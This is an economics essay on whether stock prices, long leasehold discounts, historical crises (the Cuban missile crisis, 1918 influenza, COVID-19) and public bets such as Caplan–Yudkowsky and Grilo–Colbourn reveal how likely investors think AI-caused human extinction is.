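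The price of the whole stock market reflects what shareholders expect over the long run. In May 2026, dividends on the S&P 500 were 1.06% of its price. If shareholders require a return of about 8%, made up of the 2.7% yield on inflation-linked bonds and an assumed 5 points for risk, they must expect dividends to grow by about 7% a year. If they also feared a 1% yearly chance of extinction that bond yields didn't reflect, they would have to expect growth of about 8% to pay the same price.

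### What staff and backers reveal

Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, defended the high prices of AI companies by arguing that investors must expect enormous returns. "Why else would they take the risk?" he asked, as quoted in *AI's double bubble trouble*. Critics of the AI companies make a similar argument about the staff, saying that engineers who truly believed their work might kill everyone would resign, so those who stay and collect shares must not believe it.

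Some AI company employees say they believe AI could cause human extinction. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade", according to Fortune (2026). He could sincerely believe this and still work there if he thinks that the company will build the technology with or without him and that his work makes it safer.

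Keeping the shares shows even less, because extinction would also destroy the value of anything else the owner could hold. Suppose an employee can keep $1 in her company's shares or move it into a fund that holds the whole market. She thinks AI is as likely to boom as to disappoint. In a boom, her shares would grow to $4 and the fund to $2. If AI disappoints, the shares would be worth $1 and the fund $1.50. With no risk of extinction, the shares are worth $2.50 on average and the fund $1.75. If a boom might also kill everyone, both averages fall, but the shares remain the better choice as long as the chance of extinction in a boom is below 75%. Because she thinks a boom is only 50% likely, she could believe that humanity has a 37% chance of dying out and still keep her shares. An outside investor who plans to sell within a year needs to worry only about the chance of extinction in that year.

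Someone who fears AI may also have a reason to buy AI shares. A commenter on the appendix argued that people who want to donate to reduce the danger should own them, because their donations would do the most good if AI advanced quickly and the least if it came to little. Someone who believes in AI profits could buy the same shares, and so could an accountant who expects AI to take her job.

Giving up shares is more informative than keeping them, since it costs money. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares vested, and told Axios in *Scoop* (2026) that he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's valuation. That makes his warning harder to dismiss as marketing. Giving up the shares doesn't show what probability he puts on extinction, because he may have done it to speak freely or to avoid taking part. He also still owns shares in OpenAI, his previous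 employer.

### What very long leases imply

Shares pay dividends indefinitely, so a share's price combines expectations about next year with expectations about the next century. Housing prices can help separate them. Many flats in Britain and Singapore are sold as leaseholds, which give the buyer the property for a fixed period, often 99 or 999 years. A freehold lasts forever. The difference in price between a 100-year lease and a freehold on an identical property is what buyers will pay today for the use of the property from year 100 onwards.

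Giglio, Maggiori and Stroebel (2014), in *Very Long-Run Discount Rates*, compared sales of similar homes and found that 100-year leases sold for 10% to 15% less than freeholds. Leases of more than 700 years sold for the same price. If rents grow at a rate g and buyers discount them at r, the gap for a lease of T years is

e^(−(r − g)T).

A gap of 10% to 15% at 100 years implies that r − g is between 1.9% and 2.3%. Giglio and colleagues concluded that buyers discount rents more than a century away at less than 2.6% a year.

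That rate includes any fear of extinction, so buyers cannot have expected a long-run extinction risk above 2.6% a year. This limit is very loose, because a risk of 2.6% a year would leave humanity only a 7% chance of surviving a century. The observed gap would also fit buyers who expected a risk of 0.6% a year, which amounts to a 45% chance of extinction within a century, if they were otherwise more patient than the estimate suggests.

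The gap is almost useless for detecting a danger concentrated in the next few decades, which is what most people who fear AI have in mind. Suppose r − g is 2.1%, so that the gap is 12.2%. A 10% chance that humanity dies out thirty years from now would lower the value of both the lease and the freehold, so the gap would shrink only to 11.6%, which is well within the range of the estimates. The sales also took place before 2014, when few buyers were likely to be thinking about AI.

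More recently, *Dynamics of the Long Term Housing Yield* (Bäcker-Peral, Hazell and Mian, 2025) studied how much a British flat gains in value when its owner extends the lease, usually by 90 years. It estimates that the long-run housing yield, which corresponds to r − g, fell from about 5.2% in the early 2000s to 2.7% in 2024. The yield therefore didn't rise as AI became a public worry after ChatGPT. A permanent increase of one percentage point in the extinction hazard should have raised it by a point, unless something else offset the effect.

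Economists still disagree about how to measure these rates. *Rates of discount past* (Silva and Szumilo, 2026) repeated the earlier study with public records and found the same basic link between price and lease length, but the link disappeared after comparing flats within the same building or allowing for the original length of the lease. Bäcker-Peral and colleagues avoid some of this difficulty by following the same flat before and after its lease is extended, but their figure for the mid-2000s is about 3 percentage points higher than the earlier study implies. For comparison, a 3% yearly risk of extinction would leave humanity only a 5% chance of lasting a century.

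## How asset prices have responded to nuclear danger and pandemics

Investors have traded through dangers that might have destroyed the markets. The closest case to a threat of extinction is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came near to nuclear war while the New York Stock Exchange opened every weekday.

### Prices during the missile crisis

President Kennedy told Americans about the Soviet missiles in Cuba on Monday 22 October, after the stock market had closed. He announced a naval blockade and said the country would not shrink from the risk of nuclear war. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles on Sunday 28 October. The table shows the Dow Jones index of thirty large American companies over those days.

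| Trading day | News | Dow at close | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 22 October | Rumours of a crisis; Kennedy speaks after the close | 568.60 | −0.8% |
| Tuesday 23 October | First trading after the speech | 558.06 | −1.9% |
| Wednesday 24 October | Khrushchev writes that he will not act rashly | 576.68 | +3.3% |
| Thursday 25 October | Stand-off continues | 570.86 | −1.0% |
| Friday 26 October | Stand-off continues | 569.02 | −0.3% |
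| Monday 29 October | First trading after the Soviet climbdown | 579.35 | +1.8% |

Tuesday's fall was the largest in four months, according to Time magazine's account of that week. Shares also dropped in London, Frankfurt, Tokyo and Johannesburg, and the prices of sugar, grain, copper and rubber rose. Gold reached its highest price of the year in London, but at $35.175 an ounce it was only half a percent above the official American price of $35.

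These are small movements for a week in which millions of people might have died. Finer (2021), in *No Shock Waves Through Wall Street?*, the most detailed study of the subject, puts Tuesday's fall across all listed American shares at 2.63%. Mexican shares rose that day. American shares had fallen by 6.95% on 28 May of the same year, for reasons nobody has established. Burdekin and Siklos (2022), in *Armageddon and the Stock Market*, found eleven days in the early 1960s on which Canadian shares fell further than at the height of the crisis.

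Bond prices moved even less. The ten-year Treasury yield stayed between 3.88% and 3.95% throughout October, according to Convex Trade's *10Y Treasury Yield in 1962*. If investors had suddenly seen a 1% chance that everyone would die within weeks, the theory of extinction and interest rates predicts that the yield would have risen by 10 basis points, more than the month's entire range. A 9% chance would have raised it by nearly one percentage point.

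The prediction is even more extreme for four-week Treasury bills. A 1% chance that a bill will never be worth anything should add about 13 percentage points to its yearly yield, because the buyer needs an extra 1% every four weeks. The yield fell by half a basis point on the Tuesday.

Investors may have seen danger even if the yield did not rise. Moving money from bills to a bank gives no protection against the end of the world. The yield rises only if people would rather spend their money than lend it, and few people can usefully spend their savings in four weeks. The theory therefore works much better for a danger spread over years than for one that will pass or kill everyone within a month.

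### Firms in likely target cities

Finer looked for fear of nuclear war by comparing how different companies' shares moved after Kennedy's speech. He expected a war to do more harm to companies based in large cities, because American military planners and the public both thought those cities would be hit first. His sample had 387 listed companies with headquarters in the ten most populous metropolitan areas and 214 with headquarters elsewhere.

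The big-city companies fell 0.73 percentage points more on the Tuesday, after allowing for differences in industry and in how closely their shares usually follow the market. The gap was 0.99 points among the larger half of companies and too small to distinguish from chance among the rest. Companies in Florida, which is close to Cuba, fell about 3 points more than those in the states Finer used for comparison, but the sample included only six Florida companies.

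Finer then randomly assigned companies to big cities a thousand times, and rarely got a gap as large as the real one. He also measured the gap on every trading day in a window of about four years, and on few days was it as large as on 23 October. Among large companies, the gap shrank as the crisis eased, as expected if fear of war caused it.

The study's main weakness is that it locates companies by their headquarters, which are a poor guide to where their factories and customers are. This should have made the gap smaller, so it doesn't explain why Finer found one. But big-city shares also tended to fall more than others when the whole market fell, and about a third of the companies were in the New York area, so one city has a large influence on the result. Ten companies in states with important military bases, which planners expected to be hit very heavily, didn't fall more than others.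 Among smaller companies, the gap grew after the first day and was still there when the crisis ended, although a gap caused by fear of attack should have closed by then.

If the gap is real, it gives a rough idea of how much more likely investors thought a nuclear war had become. If a war would have wiped out the value of big-city companies and halved that of the others, a gap of 0.73 points corresponds to a rise of about 1.5 points in the market-based probability of war.

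The fall in the whole market gives a similar figure. If a war would have halved share prices, a fall of 2.63% means the market-based probability rose by about 5 points. Survivors who could afford only half as much would value an extra dollar four times as highly if σ is 2, so the actual probability would have risen by about 1.4 points. If half the investors expected to be killed, and saw no use for money in that case, the rise would be about 2.7 points. These figures assume the shares fell only because of the danger of war on American soil, but investors also expected higher military spending and less consumption. Aircraft makers beat the rest of the market by more than 4 points on the Tuesday, and toy companies trailed it by about 4.

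People at the time reported much greater fear. In tense periods of the Cold War, almost half of Americans told the polling company Gallup that another world war was likely within five years, and most expected it to involve nuclear weapons. Finer used these answers and the dates of earlier crises to estimate that college graduates, who were more likely than others to own shares, would have put the chance of a typical crisis ending in nuclear war at 9%. Kennedy's adviser Theodore Sorensen recalled that the president put the odds of war in 1962 between one in three and even.

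Finer built a model to test whether investors with the beliefs reported in the surveys would have sold so few shares. In the model, they do so only if they are less afraid of risk than economists usually assume, which makes it hard to explain the extra return that shares have historically paid over bonds. Finer also suggests that investors may have underreacted, or that the surveys may not show what they believed. The last explanation is quite likely, because his 9% estimate depends on several guesses about what people meant when they called a war "likely".

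The model also suggests that most of the effect on prices came before October 1962. In the model, share prices fell by about 4.6% when relations went from calm to tense and by 2.6% when a tense period turned into a crisis. A test that covers only the days after an alarming announcement could therefore miss most of the effect of investors' fear.

### Saving under the threat of nuclear war

The Cold War also lets economists test whether people who expect to die in a catastrophe save less. In 1986 the economist Joel Slemrod compared American saving since the Second World War with the Doomsday Clock, on which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* shows how close it thinks the world is to nuclear disaster. Americans saved less when the clock was closer to midnight.

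The clock is a crude measure of public fear. It stayed at seven minutes to midnight from 1960 to 1963, even during the missile crisis. Its keepers changed it only a few times a decade, and many other influences on saving also changed slowly. Later events didn't support the theory either. The clock moved back to seventeen minutes in 1991, further from midnight than ever, and the American saving rate fell by about half over the following decade. Rising share prices probably explain much of that fall, but they could just as easily have produced a false link in the earlier data.

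Slemrod (1990) compared private saving rates in wealthy countries in the early 1980s with Gallup polls, taken in many of them, about the chance of a world war. Where the share of people who thought a war likely was 10 percentage points higher, the saving rate was about 4 points lower, after allowing for other influences on saving.

That effect is too large for fear alone to explain. If people normally save 10% of their income, and an extra tenth of the population comes to expect a war and stops saving, the national saving rate falls by only 1 point. To lower it by 4 points, those people would have to spend about 30% more than they earn. The rest of the population may also have become more worried without thinking a war likely. But with about twenty countries in the sample, a few that happened to combine pessimism with low saving could also produce the result.

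A better-designed 1993 study by Bruce Russett and Slemrod surveyed Americans as the Cold War was ending. People who thought nuclear war had become less likely tended to report saving more. Comparing individuals avoids the problem of differences between countries but leaves another problem, because optimistic people may expect both peace and a better job. All three studies point in the direction that Chow and colleagues need, but they don't give a trustworthy estimate of how much less people save, and none measured interest rates.

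The interest rates of the time are hard to reconcile with the surveys. Finer estimated that the median college graduate put the chance of nuclear war within five years at 15% when relations were calm and 25% when they were tense, or about 3.3% and 5.8% a year. If savers had expected a war to make bonds worthless, these risks should have raised real yields by the same amounts. But the ten-year yield never went above 4.13% in 1962, when inflation was about 1%, so the real yield was roughly 3%. The Ramsey rule gives the same yield without any fear of war, with ρ at 1%, σ at 1 and growth of 2%.

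One reason may be that most people didn't expect a nuclear war to cause extinction. In a 1963 survey that Finer cites, the majority believed that the country could recover. People who expected to survive in poverty had reason to save more, which would lower interest rates. In Finer's model, greater tension lowers the yield on Treasury bills by around a tenth of a percentage point. So the Cold War is a poor test of the claim that fear of extinction raises rates, but it does show that long-term yields can look ordinary for years despite widespread talk of a coming catastrophe.

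### The influenza of 1918

Most people survive pandemics, so pandemics should affect asset prices differently from extinction. In a 2020 working paper, Robert Barro, José Ursúa and Joanna Weng estimated that the influenza of 1918 to 1920 killed 39 million people in 43 countries, or about 2% of the world's population. They also estimated that it reduced GDP by 6% and consumption by 8% in a typical country.

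Barro and his co-authors also found some evidence that countries with higher death rates had lower real returns on shares and, especially, on short-term government debt. These are the returns investors received, which aren't the same as the returns they demanded. For example, unexpected inflation lowers the real return on a bill an investor already holds. The data are also yearly and overlap with the First World War, though the researchers allowed for deaths in battle.

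The 1918 influenza pandemic killed about one person in fifty worldwide, but its effect is hard to see in American share prices. The Dow rose by about 10% in 1918, although the deadliest wave came that autumn, and by about 30% in 1919. The end of the war in November 1918 was good news for companies and probably outweighed the effect of the disease on prices.

### Share prices in early 2020

The coronavirus pandemic is more useful for judging foresight, because there are daily prices and a clear record of what the public knew. China had reported a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan by the end of 2019. On 23 January 2020 it closed off Wuhan, a city of about 11 million people, and a week later the World Health Organization declared an international emergency. Yet the S&P 500 kept rising and reached a record on 19 February, then fell 34% by 23 March.

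Investors had some reason to wait. Governments had contained SARS, a related virus, in 2003 after fewer than 800 deaths, and in January 2020 nobody could be sure that they wouldn't contain the new virus too. But a modest chance of a pandemic should have visibly lowered prices. If investors had seen a 25% chance that the virus would cut the index by a third, the index would have been about 8% lower than without the virus. Unless other news was very good, the index's record high in February suggests that they put the chance at no more than a few percent, or hadn't thought about it much.

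Stefano Ramelli and Alexander Wagner compared American companies during the COVID-19 outbreak and found that, from January 2020, those with more exposure to China and to foreign trade did worse than others. After the virus spread in Italy in late February, companies with a lot of debt and little cash suffered most. So traders noticed the outbreak at once, but for a month they treated it as a problem for companies that did business with China, and were slow to consider that it might reach everyone.

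Government bond yields started falling slightly before share prices did. The ten-year Treasury yield fell from about 1.9% at the start of January to about 1.6% on the day shares reached their record, and to about 0.5% on 9 March. Theory predicts that yields fall when people fear a disaster they expect to survive. The yield rose back above 1% within days, as investors sold even safe bonds to raise cash.

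Dividend futures help to show what shareholders feared. These contracts pay whatever dividends the companies in an index distribute in a given year, so their prices separate the near future from the distant one. Niels Gormsen and Ralph Koijen used them to find that, during the crash, investors expected lower dividends over the next few years. But companies in the S&P 500 were paying out a little under 2% of their share price each year, so cancelling every dividend for two years would justify a fall of only about 4%. The other 30 points of the fall must have come from fear of lasting damage or from investors demanding a higher return for taking risk. The index was back at a record by August, so reading the March price as a forecast of the damage would have been much too pessimistic.

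The historian Ferguson (2020) argued in *1914 and 2020* that the first phase of the pandemic resembled the opening months of the First World War, with financial panic and economic dislocation. Ferguson (2008) shows that the war surprised London's well-connected investors. The assassination that led to it took place on 28 June 1914, but European sales of American assets didn't start to push the pound up sharply against the dollar until 23 July. In both 1914 and 2020, investors took about four weeks to act on a danger that newspapers had reported on their front pages.

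The delay in 2020 counts against the idea that low bond yields show AI to be safe, since investors with a great deal of money at stake overlooked public evidence. It also counts against Yudkowsky's view that nobody could profit from being right early. Someone who shorted the S&P 500 on the day Wuhan closed would have been down about 1% after four weeks but up about 28% after eight, with plenty of time to spend the money. The bet worked because other investors could watch the number of cases rise. A bet on an AI catastrophe would likewise depend on other investors recognising the danger while there was still time to spend the gains.

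### The lithium producer and the space shuttle

People who trust markets to spot hidden dangers often cite two cases in which share prices revealed something the public didn't know. In the first, in 1954, the economist Armen Alchian tried to identify the secret fuel in the new American hydrogen bomb. Alchian, who worked at RAND, a research institute for the US military, listed the companies that produced the plausible candidates, followed their share prices, and concluded that the fuel was lithium. RAND withdrew his paper and destroyed it.

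Joseph Newhard repeated the exercise in 2014 with the original prices. The United States tested a lithium-fuelled bomb on 1 March 1954. Within three weeks, shares in the Lithium Corporation of America were up 48%, and they ended the month up 28%. Neither the other candidates nor the Dow had comparable gains. Finer cites this work as evidence that investors can infer classified information.

The second case is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986. Michael Maloney and Harold Mulherin studied the shares of the four main companies that built it. All four fell within minutes. Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, ended the day down about 12%, and the other three ended it down 2% to 3%. A presidential commission confirmed in June that a seal in one of Thiokol's boosters had failed.

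Both examples are impressive, but they wouldn't have become famous if the wrong company's shares had fallen most. A company's shares may also fall furthest because the company depends most on the shuttle, whoever was to blame.

Even if traders did work out the answers, their task was much easier than estimating the chance of extinction. The accident had already happened, so they only needed to decide which of four companies was responsible. Engineers at Thiokol had worried about the seals for months, so somebody knew the answer and could have traded on it or told someone who did. Traders who sold Thiokol shares and bought another contractor's would also be alive when the commission reported. If AI were about to kill everyone, traders would have no unaffected company to buy instead, and nobody would be left to confirm that they were right.

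Traders in 1954 worked out that the hydrogen bomb would increase demand for lithium, and they made money by buying shares in a lithium producer. Their trades don't reveal whether they thought hydrogen bombs would one day destroy the country. Similarly, buying Nvidia shares today doesn't reveal whether an investor thinks AI is dangerous.

### Why investors might stay calm

Prices can stay calm during a crisis because investors think the risk is small, because they aren't thinking about it, or because they see no trade that would help them. Commentators have offered all three explanations for 1962, although the evidence rules out some versions of them.

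In *The Cuban missile crisis never happened* (2014), a post on The Market Monetarist, the economist Lars Christensen argues that the risk was small. He suggests that investors may have understood the danger better than the Kennedy administration did, since shares had already dropped more than 20% in the months before the announcement. He also suggests that they were right, because there was no war.

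The timing of the Dow's fall in 1962 doesn't fit the Cuban missile crisis. The index reached its low of 524.55 in June, according to StatMuse's *dow jones chart by month 1962 values*, and had recovered to 609 by the end of August. The first missiles reached Cuba in September. The absence of war is also weak evidence that the risk was low. Peace had a 99% chance if the chance of war was 1%, and a 70% chance if it was 30%, so the outcome favours the lower figure by a factor of only 1.4.

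Investors also didn't know how dangerous the crisis was. As Ferguson points out, the public didn't know that American bombers were on the highest level of alert short of war, or that Soviet troops in Cuba had nuclear weapons they could have fired at an invading army. Even Kennedy didn't know about those weapons. Prices could have reflected public information fairly well and still have greatly understated the danger.

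Econlib (2017) warned readers not to be reassured by small market reactions, because even if the crisis raised the chance of nuclear war by only one percentage point, it was still among the worst events in American history. On the rough figures above, share prices implied an increase of about that size.

It is much less likely that investors overlooked the danger. The speech replaced prime-time television, the newspapers wrote about little else, and shares in aircraft makers and toy companies moved in opposite directions the next day. The Dow also rose 1.8% on the first trading day after the Soviet climbdown and 10% in November, although other economic news may have helped. If investors had never worried about war, the end of the crisis would have given them no reason to buy shares.

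The remaining explanation is that investors worried but could do nothing useful about it. The Billfold's *The Stock Market Isn’t Worried About Nuclear War* (2017) quotes a Wall Street Journal writer's rule that the larger the possible war, the smaller the market reaction should be. If the only outcomes are peace and the destruction of everything, nobody gains by selling shares. The Economist took the same view during the crisis, writing that business reactions had been bewildered "for the good reason that no considered view is possible." Ferguson thinks this is the best explanation for the small price movements.

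The contrast with ordinary wars supports him. Investors in London began selling German bonds almost as soon as Hitler took power in January 1933, and shares in the arms maker Vickers rose fivefold by 1936. When the Korean War broke out in 1950, the Dow fell from 224 to 214 and the prices of copper, rubber and tin jumped. In each case investors could name assets that would be worth more after a war. But people also react weakly to danger in their own country, even when they could still move their money. Burdekin and Siklos cite research showing that the main share indices in France and Poland fell by less than 25% from their peaks before Germany conquered the two countries, although investors there could have bought American shares or gold.

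Finer considers his results a counterargument to Ferguson, because investors who had given up on analysing nuclear war wouldn't have marked down companies in New York more than others. He is right about a war that some companies would survive, but his comparison can't detect fear of a war that nobody would survive, because that fear would lower both groups of shares by the same proportion. Investors may have priced in the first risk and ignored the second.

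Better evidence of what investors believed would have to come from outside the market. If bondholders in October 1962 had privately put the chance of total destruction at 10%, their calm would show that prices can't register such a belief, but it would be easy to understand if they had put the chance at one in a thousand. Finer had to rely on polls of the general public taken in other years. Behaviour can also reveal fear. Paul Raschky and Liang Choon Wang found that births rose nine months after the crisis in states closer to Cuba, which they took as a sign that people had cared less about the future. But the rise in Florida was nearly 0.2 births per thousand women, too small to be strong evidence.

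The same evidence would help with AI, and researchers can still collect it. They could ask a panel of bond traders, anonymously and every few months, how likely they think human extinction is within thirty years and whether that belief affects what they buy. If the traders who gave high figures held the same bonds as everyone else, yields couldn't measure their beliefs.

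## Bets in which the sceptic pays first

A bet between two named people is easier to interpret than a bond yield. Nobody can collect winnings after extinction, so the sceptic pays first, and the pessimist repays a larger sum on an agreed date if humanity is still alive. If the pessimist is right, he can spend the money before extinction and never repays it. Otherwise, the sceptic makes a profit.

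A bet in which the sceptic pays first is an unsecured loan. When Caplan announced his 2017 bet with Yudkowsky, the economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how it differed from any other loan, and whether he would have to pay back his mortgage if the world ended. He wouldn't, so every mortgage contains a small bet on the end of the world. But banks and their customers rarely think about that possibility, whereas Caplan and Yudkowsky chose their terms because they disagreed about it.

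The sceptic's loan has to be unsecured, or the pessimist gains nothing from it. Suppose the pessimist receives $100, owes $200, and must leave the $200 with a third party until the repayment date. Until then, he has $100 less to spend than if he had never made the bet. The sceptic therefore has to trust a borrower who doubts that humanity will survive until the debt is due.

### The wager between Caplan and Yudkowsky

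Under terms Yudkowsky drafted, Caplan sent him $100 in January 2017, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200 unless unaligned AI ends the world before 1 January 2030. The $200 rises with American consumer prices, so if inflation averages 3% a year, he will owe about $294.

Most of the bet's text defines the end of the world. Caplan wins if there are still biological humans "running around on the surface of the Earth". Yudkowsky's deeper worry is that an AI outside human control will use up the universe's resources on things of no value, but Caplan wins even if that has begun, as long as some humans who haven't uploaded their minds to computers remain on Earth. Caplan also wins if somebody in control of an AI deliberately uses it to end the world, but not if the world ends because somebody with good intentions built a powerful AI and let it loose. Neither man can argue that the world has secretly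 ended and an AI is hiding the fact. If Yudkowsky dies first, his main heir takes on the debt, provided the inheritance is worth more than $200.

Under these definitions, Caplan loses only if AI causes human extinction. He would win if a war killed nine people in ten, or if an asteroid killed everyone. Caplan said he would have accepted the same odds on the world ending from any cause, since he couldn't collect in any of those cases.

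Caplan and Yudkowsky gave different reasons for betting. Caplan considers Yudkowsky's fear "fanciful" and wanted to bridge the gap between them. He described the wager as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5% a year, because at that rate he could have doubled his $100 without Yudkowsky's help. He thought rates that high were very unlikely, but far more likely than the end of the world.

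Yudkowsky explained in a comment that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one that the Go program AlphaGo would not beat the champion Lee Sedol and one that Donald Trump would not become president. Caplan had won all his public bets. Yudkowsky proposed to exploit this by betting Caplan that the world would end, in the hope that Caplan would win again. He stressed that the bet didn't necessarily reflect a firm view about AI, but added that survival until 2030 seemed like the most he could reasonably ask for from Caplan's winning streak.

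It is hard to say how much of this was a joke. In June 2017 a commenter on Econlib (2017) suggested that Caplan's record might only show that he picked easy bets, and Yudkowsky replied that Caplan's many wins meant "something important". That record may end soon, since Caplan concedes in *Explosive Growth Bet* that Matthew Barnett, who expects AI to speed up economic growth enormously, "seems likely to beat me" on another bet about AI.

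### The break-even probability

The terms of such a bet imply a probability of extinction at which the pessimist breaks even. Suppose he receives $1 now and, if humanity survives, owes R dollars in today's purchasing power after T years. Let p be the probability of extinction before the debt falls due. Let i be his real discount rate, the yearly rate at which he trades money now for money later in a world that survives. This might be the return on his savings or, if he is in debt, the interest he pays.

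He repays with probability 1 − p, and each dollar he repays after T years costs him only 1 / (1 + i)^T dollars today. So the debt costs him (1 − p) × R / (1 + i)^T. He breaks even when this equals the $1 he received:

p = 1 − (1 + i)^T / R

The discount rate must leave out the fear of extinction, because p already includes it.

In the 2017 bet, R is 2 and T is 13. With i at 2%, a dollar grows to $1.29 over thirteen years. Dividing that by 2 gives 0.65, so Yudkowsky expects to gain if he thinks the chance of extinction is above 35%. With i at 0% the break-even probability is 50%, and with i at 5% it is 6%.

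A debt that doubles in thirteen years carries a real interest rate of about 5.5%. Anyone with a higher discount rate than that, such as a person paying off a credit card, should accept Caplan's $100 even if they are certain the world will survive.

Bond theory gives the same result. If i is 2%, a constant extinction hazard of 3.3% a year accounts for the other 3.5 points of interest, and implies a 35% probability of extinction over thirteen years. Unlike a bond yield, the rate on the bet is set by two people, so one can ask each of them why he accepted it.

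### What the 2017 terms show about each man

The break-even probability is only an upper limit on the sceptic's estimate and a lower limit on the pessimist's, assuming that both men bet to make money. If both discount at 2%, a sceptic who is certain of survival gains from any repayment above $129, and a pessimist who puts extinction at 90% gains from any repayment below about $1,290. They could have agreed on any amount in between, and $200 is near the bottom of that range.

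The bet puts only a loose limit on how likely Caplan thinks extinction is. If he could otherwise have earned 2% a year, he gains as long as he thinks there is at least a 65% chance that Yudkowsky will pay. The other 35% has to cover extinction, default and forgetfulness, so someone seriously worried about AI could have made the same bet. At 5% a year, his $100 would have grown to $189 by 2030, and he would have needed to be 94% sure of collecting the $200.

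One reader, Ted Sanders, called the wager a bet on three things: that the world survives, that real interest rates stay low, and that both men or their estates remember to settle in 2030. He thought the last mattered most. Another reader pointed out that Yudkowsky's creditworthiness might depend on his beliefs about AI, and expected Caplan to reassess that creditworthiness as the risk became clearer. A borrower who becomes more convinced that extinction is near has less reason to save money for 2030.

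The minimum probability of extinction implied by Yudkowsky's bet depends almost entirely on his discount rate. At 2% he would have needed to believe that extinction was at least 35% likely by 2030. At 5% a belief of 6% would have been enough, and above 5.5% he needed no belief in extinction. This arithmetic alone rules out a confident conclusion about what he expected. He also said that he was trying to use Caplan's luck to save the world, so the bet shows almost nothing about his beliefs.

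An older, smaller bet is more revealing. In 2008, someone who later commented on Caplan's announcement as entirelyuseless paid Yudkowsky $10. Yudkowsky must pay back $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if anyone ever creates unaligned superintelligent AI and the world survives it. If the AI arrives twenty years after the bet and Yudkowsky discounts future money at 2% a year, he can expect to gain only if he puts the chance of having to pay below 1.5%. He might have accepted because he expected unaligned superintelligence to kill everyone, or because he doubted that anybody would ever build it. His writings make the first explanation much more likely. For $10, though, he may not have calculated very carefully.

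### Grilo and Colbourn

The largest of these bets on extinction, described in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024), is between two people who donate to charity. Vasco Grilo had given 78% of his past donations to a fund that mainly supports AI safety. He had since become more sceptical about the danger and wanted to win money for animal charities instead, so he looked for someone very worried about AI to bet against. Greg Colbourn thought that human-level AI was at most five years away and had about a 90% chance of causing doom. Grilo put the risk of extinction at about one in ten million a year.

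Grilo sent €10,000 to PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI. If Colbourn or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027, they must pay €20,000 in January 2028 to Grilo or a charity he chooses. The sum rises with US consumer prices from April 2024, so inflation of 3% a year would bring it to about €22,300. Unlike the 2017 text, the agreement doesn't mention how the world ends, so Colbourn's debt would lapse after any event that killed him and his heirs.

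The money doubles in 3.67 years, equivalent to a real interest rate of about 21% a year. Colbourn's break-even probability is 50% with no discounting, 46% at a 2% discount rate and 40% at 5%. Ordinary discount rates have little effect on the answer because the period is so short. We can therefore infer much more about the pessimist's beliefs from this bet than from the 2017 one.

Colbourn's stated beliefs are close to these figures. According to Grilo, Colbourn's median date for extinction was a little after January 2028, so he put the chance of extinction before the deadline slightly below 50%. Grilo concluded that Colbourn expected to lose a little money, but this ignores interest. If Colbourn's probability was 45%, he expected to repay €11,000 on average. At a discount rate of 5%, that repayment had a present value of about €9,200, so he expected to gain about €800.

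The bet implies a lower probability of extinction if Colbourn discounts at a higher rate, as he had reason to do. He hoped that his start-up investments and cryptocurrency would more than double his money by the deadline if humanity survived. Anyone who can count on more than doubling their money in 3.67 years should accept these terms even if they see no risk of extinction. He also thought that €10,000 would do far more good for PauseAI in 2024 than €20,000 would in 2028. Another motive for the bet was to show in public that he was serious.

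One commenter thought Colbourn had made a bad bet, because he could have taken out a four-year personal loan for €10,000 and repaid about €15,000. Colbourn replied that banks wouldn't lend to him because he had no stable income. He could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10%, but feared that the rate might go above 15%. If those rates measure his discount rate, his break-even probability of extinction within four years was between 16% and 29%, which is still far above the probability that most people give.

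Grilo also calculated that he would gain from the bet if he expected to recover at least 60% of the €20,000, and he expected to recover 90%. He invests in a global share fund, and he reckoned such shares had returned 5% a year after inflation since 1900. At that rate, his €10,000 would have grown to about €12,000 by the deadline. The terms would have suited anyone in his position who put the combined chance of extinction and default below 40%, so they are no evidence for his figure of one in ten million a year, which he supports with other arguments.

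The debt is unsecured, as the 10% he expected to lose illustrates. Colbourn offered to stake up to $250,000 on further bets and was willing to pledge a house, but someone who had consulted a lawyer told him that a court probably wouldn't enforce such a contract. If a third party held the money, both sides would have to trust that party, and Colbourn would lose the use of the money. An automated contract holding cryptocurrency would need far more than €20,000 of it, in case the price crashed. Colbourn preferred to rely on his public reputation, which he said was worth more to him than the stakes.

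### Caplan and Colbourn

Colbourn made a second bet two years later. Caplan (2026) announced in his newsletter, *Bet On It*, on 21 April that he had paid Colbourn $250. Colbourn will repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by 1 January 2030. The other terms are the same as in the 2017 bet.

| Bet | Sceptic paid | Pessimist owes | Years | Real interest rate | Break-even at 0% | Break-even at 2% | Break-even at 5% |
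|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, January 2017 | $100 | $200 on 1 January 2030 | 13 | 5.5% | 50% | 35% | 6% |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 in January 2028 | 3.67 | 21% | 50% | 46% | 40% |
| Caplan and Colbourn, April 2026 | $250 | $500 on 1 January 2030 | 3.7 | 21% | 50% | 46% | 40% |

Caplan pointed out that he will double his money in under four years instead of thirteen, which makes this bet a much better deal for him. He added that believers in AI doom should also like their side better than in 2017, because AI has advanced much faster than most people expected.

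Both can be true, but only if the believer has become much more worried. For somebody who discounts at 2%, the 2017 terms were fair if the extinction hazard was 3.3% a year, while the 2026 terms are fair only if it is about 15% a year. Faster progress in AI would have to raise the estimated hazard almost fivefold to make the new bet as attractive as the old one.

Colbourn's published estimates of the risk were high enough for the bet to favour him. In 2024 he said he saw about a 50% chance that humanity would survive the next five years. If he had the same view of the period to 2030 when he bet with Caplan, he expected to repay $250 on average. Discounted at 5%, that repayment was worth about $209 at the time of the bet, so his expected gain was about $41.

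The new terms again set only a loose limit on what Caplan believes. If he could have earned 2% a year elsewhere, he expects to gain as long as he thinks there is more than a 54% chance that Colbourn will pay. He needed a 65% chance in 2017, so someone who had grown more worried about AI could have accepted the 2026 bet more easily than the first one. Caplan's own words are much better evidence of his view than his willingness to lend at 21%.

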